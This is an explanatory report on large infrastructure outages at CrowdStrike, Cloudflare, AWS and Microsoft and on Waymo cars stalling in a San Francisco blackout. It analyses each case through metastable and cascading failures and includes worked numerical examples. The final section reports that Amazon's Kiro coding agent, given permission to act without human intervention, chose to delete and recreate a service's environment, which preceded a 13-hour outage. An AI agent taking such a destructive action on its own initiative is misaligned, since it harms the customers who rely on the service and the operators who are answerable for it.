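Internal errors rarely come and go like this, so staff suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a network with traffic. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of large ones. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at about the same time, and some staff thought an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's network.

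The staged rollout had made the fault harder to find, because an engineer looking for a sudden change at 11:28, when customers' errors began, would have found only a gradual one. The rollout covered the permission change but not the resulting file, which still went to the whole network at once.

By 13:37 staff were confident that the feature file was responsible. They stopped releasing new files at 14:24 and had sent out a good one by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began. All services were back by 17:06. Cloudflare could repair its network much faster than CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers, because its servers kept running when the proxy failed, so staff could still send them a new file.

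Cloudflare's own security products slowed the response. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published that December, says that access controls kept some staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. After the main repair, a surge of login attempts and retries slowed the login system for most of another hour.

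### The kill switch, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte to detect more attacks, using the company's gradual deployment system.

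According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it did not affect customers, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

The testing tool worked through a firewall rule whose only action was to run a second set of rules. Staff turned the tool off with a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch many times before, but never on a rule of this type. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but returned an error when it tried to record the results of the second set of rules, because a record it relied on did not exist. The defect had been in the code for years.

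The failure affected about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, and they had reversed the change everywhere within 25 minutes. After the November outage, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its planned safeguards, but this time a kill switch caused the failure, as the zirconium added for safety had in the Fermi reactor.

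Cloudflare had two versions of its proxy in service because it was moving customers from one to the other, and they failed differently:

| | Newer proxy | Older proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **18 November** | Stopped and returned errors | Passed traffic, but scored every request as zero |
| **5 December** | Worked normally | Returned errors for customers using Cloudflare's managed set of rules |

This is some evidence in favour of N-version programming. In November, having two versions let staff reduce the damage by moving two internal services to an older proxy at 13:05, more than an hour before they fixed the file. But both versions depended on the same feature file, and neither gave correct scores that day. The newer proxy is also written in Rust, a language designed to prevent the kind of defect that occurred in December, so the choice of language may have mattered more than having two versions.

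### Speed as a shared cause

The computers that crashed in July 2024 belonged to different organisations in different countries and were in most respects independent of one another. But they shared a supplier that could update all of them within minutes, so a single fault caused a common-mode failure.

The average number of failures can hide this danger. Suppose that each of 8.5 million computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day:

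- If the failures are independent, about 8,500 computers fail every day. Their owners can repair or replace them while the rest keep working.
- If every failure comes from a shared update, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 8.5 million do.

Both cases average 8,500 failures a day, but in the second, an organisation's backup computers fail with the rest and every repair company is busy. Until that happens, an organisation that looks only at its own past failures might think the second case much safer.

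Security companies distribute updates quickly because delays leave customers exposed for longer. But none of the faulty changes needed to reach every machine so quickly, although each went through a channel built for urgent ones. CrowdStrike's July file gathered information about possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare's November fault began with routine database work, and its December fault began when engineers turned off a tool that customers never used. Cloudflare acknowledged in its December plan that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

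If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of those machines and waited ten minutes, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the others would have received the update ten minutes later. However, a staged rollout detects only faults that appear during the wait. The server Knight Capital missed during its update caused no trouble until a new trading service opened days later, and the mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor went undetected through a full staged rollout in February because no pattern yet used field 21. The July file would have been easier to catch because it crashed a machine at the next named-pipe event.

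### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and made its build tools check that number for every template. It now tests each field with a specific value instead of a wildcard, and tests every new pattern before release. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike's most useful change was probably to its release process. It sends new patterns first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, pausing after each to check for crashes or false alarms. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The corrections to the template and validator prevent a repeat of the July failure, but the staged release can also limit the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

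Microsoft worked on recovery and on the kernel. In November 2024, it announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators remotely repair computers that cannot start (Microsoft, 2024). This would have addressed the slowest part of the CrowdStrike recovery. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* later reported plans to make it generally available. Microsoft also agreed with security companies that they would adopt safer ways of deploying updates.

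The larger project is to move security products out of the kernel. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected companies a private preview that July of Windows features for building products that run in user mode. That November, Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) presented resilience as part of a wider programme that also prepared Windows for AI agents. Geller describes the redesign of Windows and of security products as an unprecedented collaboration between Microsoft and its partners.

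Moving security software to user mode would make a fault like CrowdStrike's much less damaging, because Windows could close the program and keep running. A bad file could still reach every customer, and all of them could lose their protection at once. The reasons for using the kernel, such as early loading and resistance to tampering, would also remain. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.

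John Snyder, who runs a Microsoft service provider, told CRN that he could see less need for other companies' security tools if Microsoft's own became powerful enough. Replacing those tools would remove some third-party code from the kernel, but it would also make more computers depend on Microsoft's updates, so the quality of its staged rollouts would matter more.

### Cloudflare's repairs and the outage of February 2026

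Cloudflare's December 2025 plan prioritized three tasks: releasing configuration changes in stages, reviewing how each system behaves when something fails, and making emergency access easier for staff. The company's target was the end of March 2026, but part of this work caused another outage before then.

Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will receive traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, other networks no longer have a route for that traffic. Staff used to remove addresses by hand when customers asked. Because manual changes were risky, engineers wrote an automatic task to find addresses awaiting deletion and remove them.

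*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the task requested a list from an internal service and included the label "pending_delete", but gave the label no value. The service filtered by the label only if it had a value, so it returned every block of customers' addresses. The task treated them all as awaiting deletion and began removing them. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task running by itself.

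The task ran for 50 minutes before an engineer identified it and shut it down. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, roughly a quarter. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Each withdrawal took effect across the network immediately, and no automatic check stopped the process, but the damage stayed partial because the task worked through the list gradually.

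Many customers could restore their addresses themselves, but the task had also deleted the settings of about 300 blocks, which engineers had to rebuild. They finished at 23:03, just over five hours after the withdrawals began, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes. The withdrawals made Laravel's cloud service, which hosts web applications, unreachable for about 3 hours and 15 minutes (Laravel, 2026).

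Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up, published on 1 May 2026, declared the repair programme complete. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, with automatic monitoring and reversal. If a program receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the last good one. If it has no good file, it may let traffic through unchecked if that would do less harm than blocking it. Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 important internal services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. New coding rules forbid the command that halted the proxy in November, and AI reviewers flag possible violations for a person to review.

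Keeping the last good file is the strongest of these measures against a fault like November's. Each server does this separately, without relying on monitoring to detect the problem in time or on engineers to diagnose it. It would have helped less in February, when the service returned a valid but wrong list. For that kind of error, Tuber and Trumic propose an automatic stop when too many addresses disappear or they disappear too quickly, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading in a share.

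The evidence that the programme worked comes mainly from Cloudflare itself. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published that December, lists only one Cloudflare outage, the February failure, which suggests that the company had no comparable failure in the seven months after the programme finished. But this is weak evidence, because Cloudflare had previously gone six years without an outage as serious as the one in November 2025, and the defect behind the December 2025 outage was in its code for many of those years.

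## Cloud services: Amazon in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026

Cloud providers build many of their services on top of one another. When a shared service fails, the services that depend on it fail too, and may not recover when it does. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost the internet address of an important database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble for almost twelve hours more. In November 2026, Microsoft spent most of a day trying to restore the servers that connect people to their email, because restored servers failed again when they received traffic. An overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone is called a metastable failure. The theory of such failures explains much of Amazon's delay and part of Microsoft's.

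### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. To connect to it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute requests among many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Software therefore keeps the records up to date.

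One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that each DynamoDB name should point to. Another, the DNS Enactor, changes the DNS records to match the plan. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in force. It then worked through the names one by one, which normally took little time. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to keep retrying its updates. The following table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next:

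| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force for DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts applying it | | 99 |
| 2 | Is still retrying other names | Applies plan 150 to every name | 150 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 to the main name | Starts deleting plans much older than 150 | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | None |

At 23:48 Pacific time, the deletion removed every address from DynamoDB's main record in the Northern Virginia region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

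The cause was a race condition, like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor changed the main record. AWS had prevented two Enactors from changing the same record at the same moment, but had not protected the longer sequence of checking a plan and then applying it.

Running three Enactors protected the system if a machine failed, but it also allowed one Enactor to overwrite another's work. AWS could prevent another such failure by repeating the check as part of each change, or by refusing to delete a plan still in force. Refusing to publish an empty record for DynamoDB would be simpler and would work whatever caused the mistake.

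### Why other services stayed down

Engineers traced the failure to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 02:25. Computers store DNS answers temporarily, so some customers could not reconnect until about 02:40. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use them throughout, although the copies did not stay in sync with the originals.

The next problem was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, programs that behave like separate computers but share a physical machine. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected. EC2 can start a new one only on a physical machine with a current lease, a record that one of EC2's management programs is in contact with that machine. The management program renews each lease by checking the machine every few minutes. That check relied on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable.

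When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and the managers queued a new attempt for each one that expired. They were fully occupied but made no progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse.

AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting selected managers at 04:14. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 05:28 every machine had a lease again.

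The recovery then overloaded another system. A new virtual server needs network settings before it can communicate, and the program that distributes them now had hours of delayed changes to process. From 06:21 the settings arrived late, so new servers started without working connections.

Load balancers' health checks tested new servers whose network settings had not arrived, so the checks sometimes failed even though the equipment was sound. AWS's software removed that equipment from service and put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and its late results caused the software to remove more capacity. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

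Withdrawing a faulty load balancer protects customers as long as the others can carry its traffic. The protective relays in the 2003 blackout were based on a similar assumption about neighbouring power lines. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity health checks can remove.

Other services had dependencies that nobody had allowed for. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that held account details if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses, so the site locked out legitimate users. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift in every region contact a login service in Northern Virginia.

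### Triggers and sustaining effects

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for failures that engineers had known by many names, including retry storms and death spirals. In these failures, a trigger overloads the system, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. At EC2, the loss of DynamoDB was the trigger and the repeated lease attempts were the sustaining effect.

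Retries often have this effect. When a program receives no reply in time, it usually sends its request again, which adds load to servers that are already overloaded. The servers may also still be working on the original request after the sender has stopped waiting for the answer, so the system can be completely busy while doing almost no useful work.

The framework also divides normal operation into two states, stable and vulnerable. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload without help. A vulnerable system works well at its present load, but a large enough trigger could cause a lasting failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 per cent of requests, so the system can now serve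 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. Charapko defends the choice in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, provided that operators understand their workloads, design against likely triggers and protect the vulnerable parts. Accepting the risk is reasonable for most services, but it makes recovery plans more important. AWS had no established procedure for recovering its lease managers.

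Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, identified 21 metastable failures, and added one from Twitter that they could study from the inside. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers directly reduced the load in over 55 per cent of them. The sample is small and favours severe failures, since minor ones seldom lead to a public report. The researchers also had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a sustaining effect was present. The figures are therefore better evidence that metastable failures recur in serious outages than of how common they are.

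Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues to anyone who builds large systems, but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. The framework is still useful because it prompts engineers to look for both the trigger and the effect that sustains the failure. Removing the trigger may not restore service if the sustaining effect continues.

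### A worked example

Suppose a service has 100 servers that can each handle 10 requests a second, and it receives 800 requests a second. It needs 80 servers and has 20 to spare. Now suppose that 14 servers go out of use and the load rises by 5 per cent:

| Situation | Servers in use | Requests a second | Servers needed | Servers to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| 14 servers out of use | 86 | 800 | 80 | 6 |
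| Extra traffic | 100 | 840 | 84 | 16 |
| Both changes | 86 | 840 | 84 | 2 |

Either change alone leaves a reasonable margin. After both, three more failures reduce capacity to 830, less than the load of 840, and each remaining server receives 10.1 requests a second. If an overloaded server stops responding, this can become a cascading failure, in which the others receive 10.2 each, then 10.4 after the next failure, and so on until none is left.

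Now suppose that overloaded servers slow down instead of stopping. With 83 servers in use, the backlog grows by 10 requests a second. If users' programs wait five seconds for a reply, replies arrive in time until the backlog reaches 4,150 requests, or five seconds' work, after about seven minutes. From then on every reply is too late. If each program retries once, the load doubles to 1,680 requests a second and the backlog grows by 850 a second.

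At this point, returning to the normal load of 800 is not enough, because retries turn it into 1,600. Repairing all 17 missing servers as well would raise capacity only to 1,000. The system can recover only if the original requests and their retries together are less than its capacity:

L × (1 + r) < C

L is the number of original requests a second, r is the number of retries for each, and C is capacity. With one retry, 83 servers can recover only if L falls below 415, about half the load they could carry before the overload. Even with all 100 servers, L must fall below 500. The service is therefore stable below 500 requests a second and vulnerable between 500 and 1,000, so it was already vulnerable at its normal load of 800.

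Recovery may also be slow. A backlog that grows by 850 requests a second exceeds 100,000 after two minutes. If staff then cut the original load to 400 requests a second, retries double the load to 800, so the 83 servers reduce the backlog by only 30 a second and take about an hour to clear it. Once replies arrive on time, the retries stop and the servers can again carry 800 original requests a second.

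Emptying the queues is much faster. The servers can then answer new requests on time, so few programs retry and staff do not need to cut the load as much. Restarting Amazon's lease managers emptied their queues. But every program whose request was discarded may try again at once and overload the restarted servers.

A real system at Twitter behaved in a similar way without retries. Huang and colleagues describe a test that raised the load on an important service until requests began to fail. Operators then reduced the load in two steps. During the second step, the load was more than 20 per cent below its level shortly before the surge, but the queue was over 50 per cent longer and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

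The sustaining effect at Twitter was garbage collection, the routine by which a program clears memory it no longer needs. A longer queue filled more memory, so garbage collection took more processor time and left less for the queue. This reduced capacity, whereas retries increase load. A trigger can also either reduce capacity or increase load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the four resulting classes of metastable failure, one for each combination of trigger and sustaining effect.

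*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to such failures. But a model can include only the effects that its builders know can keep a failure going. AWS is also adding tests of how its lease managers recover, and it plans to limit new work in another part of EC2 based on the queue's length, which doesn't require knowing why the queue has grown.

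### The Microsoft defect

Microsoft 365 includes the Exchange Online email service, the Teams chat and meeting service, and Office programs. Users reach many of these through network gateways, servers that receive connections and pass them on. Microsoft designed its two gateway systems differently so that many services can switch to one if the other has trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect in the Windows configuration that Exchange Online's gateway servers used. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July while correcting an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which quotes the preliminary report, says the change reached all the servers over several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months. The staged rollout missed the defect, which appeared only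 under unusually heavy load.

The defect caused lock contention. Locks prevent race conditions by making processes take turns, but if many processes need the same lock, they can spend most of their time waiting. This can be worse on processors with more cores, the units that run programs side by side. Suppose that each connection needs 10 milliseconds of processing and must hold the lock for one of them:

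- A server with 8 cores can process up to 800 connections a second. They occupy the lock for 0.8 seconds of every second, so the server runs out of processing power before the lock becomes the limit.
- A server with 64 cores has enough processing power for 6,400 connections a second, but the lock allows only 1,000. The rest wait, and the waiting connections take up memory.

A load test on the smaller server would find nothing wrong with the lock, and Microsoft's tests had much the same weakness. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft tested mainly on servers with fewer cores, while the contention was worse on newer machines. The laboratory's mix of traffic also differed from what the gateway received in November. Heavier testing on the old machines might still have missed the defect. A better test would have used the newest servers in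 service and the traffic they would receive if the other gateway failed.

### From one server to most of them

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Such moves were routine, but this one increased the load and changed the mix of traffic. A few servers failed in some regions over the following hours. Almost 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service.

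In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem from the day before, but in its final report it cited planned maintenance. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the servers were due to return through "routine maintenance and health processes". A fault may therefore have removed the servers, and maintenance may have been under way to bring them back, which would make both explanations partly right.

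The outage began at 16:20 UTC, when North American traffic was near its peak. Some servers stopped responding, and Microsoft's traffic system redirected their users to others. This normally hides the loss of a server, but this time it pushed the remaining servers towards the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna gave that figure for the whole gateway, whereas El Cronista (2026), in its account of the final report, applies it to North America.

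Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, with barriers that should have kept a failure within one unit or region. Information Age quotes the company as saying that "a separate issue" kept the barriers from stopping the cascade. If the barriers had worked, a region might still have lost its email, but its traffic could not have overloaded servers elsewhere. Their failure therefore explains the global spread of the outage better than the July defect does.

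According to the final report, the Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the North American peak were within normal limits even in combination, and would have caused no disruption without the defect. That may be true, but it overstates the defect's importance. Redirecting traffic without a limit can turn any fault that appears under heavy load into a cascade, and it can still do so after the July defect is removed.

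Because the second gateway had a different design, Teams, SharePoint and several other services could move away from the faulty gateway and recover early, but Exchange Online could not move. The arrangement that let services switch gateways had also brought the Teams traffic to the faulty one that morning. A separate backup does not share the main system's defects, but whichever system takes over the other's work also takes on its load.

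### Why recovery took a day

Engineers first had to work out why the gateway was overloaded:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Exchange Online begins to fail |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that missing servers, not extra traffic, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other early remedies have not worked |
| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find that competing processes are blocking connections |
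| 07:20 | They have reversed the July change on part of the gateway |
| 10:00 | Service begins to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |

The cause was harder to find because the change was months old, and engineers investigating a sudden failure usually look for a recent one. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft's first public explanation mentioned a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change, but not the July fix.

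Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* relays a Reuters report on internal memos about the response. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats but struggled to form a clear picture because diagnostic information was scattered across several systems, a problem that adding more people would not have solved.

After the defect was identified, engineers had to write a new update to return the code to its previous state. Microsoft's usual methods include rolling back an update and using feature flags, which are settings that turn new code on or off. iTnews quotes Lamanna as saying that these could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier.

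They then had to install it on servers that had stopped responding. El Cronista lists five steps for each server:

1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it.
3. Install the correction.
4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to service.

Engineers did this for large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region. Large groups made sense because a few repaired servers would have had to handle the traffic of all the missing ones. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that returning servers had earlier become unresponsive as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Restarting a server empties its own queue but doesn't stop users' programs from trying to connect.

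Microsoft's outage resembles a metastable failure because service had still not recovered by 00:30 UTC, when the working day in New York was over and the North American peak had passed. The case is less clear than Amazon's, because the July defect was still present and may have been enough to disable returning servers without any sustaining effect. Engineers both reversed the July change and turned off some of the automatic redirection, so it is difficult to tell how much each step contributed.

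Retries helped preserve email, because email systems hold a message they cannot deliver and try again later. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost. These retries continued for many hours, whereas the programs in the worked example tried again after five seconds. Longer gaps between attempts give an overloaded system a better chance to recover.

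According to IBTimes Australia, the delay still caused problems in more than 70 countries and led to cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's National Health Service. One consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft ruled out an attack or AI as the cause.

### Microsoft's repairs

According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), Microsoft plans to redistribute traffic differently so that failures do not cascade, divide the gateway into smaller failure zones, and change how Teams traffic responds to problems. The internal memos also describe further work on load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that servers can answer the rest.

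Load shedding addresses the central weakness most directly. In the worked example, if staff or software had refused 10 of the 840 requests each second before the retries began, 83 servers would have stayed within their capacity. Once the retries began, staff or software would have had to refuse more than half of the requests. Smaller failure zones also help, but each needs its own spare capacity, and the old barriers did not stop the cascade on 12 November. Microsoft would have to test the new barriers by overloading a zone on purpose.

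Business Today reports a separate goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. An earlier fix took five to six days. An hour leaves little time for a staged rollout to reveal a fault, and the July defect stayed hidden for more than three months.

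## Learning systems in operation: robotaxis in a power cut and AI agents with operator permissions

In the failures described so far, the software faults were in code or settings that people had written, even at Cloudflare, which also used a machine-learning model. Driverless cars and AI agents rely more on learning components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands to other systems. In December 2025 a fleet of driverless cars obstructed traffic in San Francisco during a power cut, and an Amazon service in China failed after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it.

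### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, a junction where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

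In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon on 20 December but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 17:00. The cars' requests for confirmation then rose well above their usual level, and staff took longer to answer. A car waits for a reply after sending a request, so some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 17:55.

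Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stays still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. This was an average of nearly two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) incorrectly describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

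Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because many stops may have happened away from dark signals and the count of stops excludes waits of less than two minutes.

### One rule and a whole fleet

A request for confirmation costs almost nothing when one car makes it. The trouble came from hundreds of cars sharing the same staff, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a car in the blackout drives for 40 minutes on average between requests, and that a remote worker needs 30 seconds to answer each one. A single worker can then look after about 80 cars. Suppose also that eight workers are available, so together they can answer 16 requests a minute:

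| Cars in the blackout | Requests a minute if no car has to queue | Cars waiting | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | One or two | About 30 seconds |
| 400 | 10 | About five | About 30 seconds |
| 800 | 20 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 40 | 960 | 60 minutes |

With 800 cars, the queue grows until 160 are waiting. It then stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests and the other 640 send only the 16 a minute that the staff can answer. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average wait in minutes is:

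W = N / C − T

The wait in minutes is N / C − T, where N is the number of cars, C is the number of requests the staff can answer each minute, and T is the number of minutes a car drives between requests. For 800 cars, with C at 16 and T at 40, the wait is 800 / 16 − 40, or 10 minutes. Doubling the fleet without adding staff raises the wait from 10 minutes to 60.

A stationary car occupies a junction, but it doesn't multiply its requests as the retrying programs at Amazon and Microsoft did. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car separately.

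A human driver who hesitates at a dark traffic light delays the cars behind, but not drivers across the city. Waymo's cars were more tightly coupled because they all depended on the same pool of remote operators. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 of these operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. However, the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, listed the ratio of operators to cars among the details Waymo had declined to give city supervisors.

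### The emergency line

The city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), was also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension prevented new trips but did not remove the cars already standing at junctions.

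| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and later meets a disabled Waymo car |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car |
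| 17:55 | City staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |

Waymo runs the hotline so that emergency crews can have a stalled car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive (Mass Transit, 2026). According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests that had delayed its cars also slowed the hotline. The hotline was a backup for remote assistance, but the same event overloaded both.

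City staff were too busy to record every incident, so the true number was probably higher than the city's figure, and they could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average, but most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

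Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support this view, since the cars evidently recognised most dark signals. But the rule that kept a car waiting until somebody answered was part of the cars' design. A time limit, after which the car moved out of the junction if it could, would have helped even with too few staff.

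### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added a system that alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often. In the worked example, this would increase T. If cars drove for more than 50 minutes between requests instead of 40, the eight workers could keep up with 800 cars.

Fewer checks also mean relying more on the car's software. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is safe, but the count comes from Waymo, and the cars presumably requested help at the hardest junctions.

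Both changes help only with dark signals, but an earthquake could give cars many other reasons to ask for help, such as rubble, crowds or closed roads. Removing cars early would work in all these cases. Taking 160 of the 800 cars off the road would end the queue in the example, much as disconnecting some customers could have prevented the 2003 blackout. Early removal would require an alert triggered by the total number of requests, whatever their cause, and somewhere for the cars to go. On 20 December, Waymo began recalling cars at about 15:00, but only because its own buildings had lost power.

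Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans, test them with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address.

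The city has the stronger argument, because the wait for an answer can grow much faster than the fleet. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, puts Waymo's fleet at over 4,000 cars about a year after the blackout. Waymo can avoid longer queues by adding staff or reducing requests, but outsiders need data to check whether it has done so. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. It published the total three weeks later, but the city still did not know where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

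From 1 July 2026, a California law requires companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator on the hotline within 30 seconds. The city also wanted to send its "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, which would keep cars away from emergencies without a telephone call. Waymo would not commit to this at the March hearing.

### Kiro and the cost-reporting service

The incidents involving AI agents were much smaller than the San Francisco disruption. The public evidence about them is limited mainly to unnamed employees' accounts, company statements and one customer's post. Nobody outside the companies has published a reconstruction like those of the 2003 blackout or the NATS failure.

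In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in part of AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes without human intervention. According to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to delete and recreate the service's environment, the set of resources it runs on.

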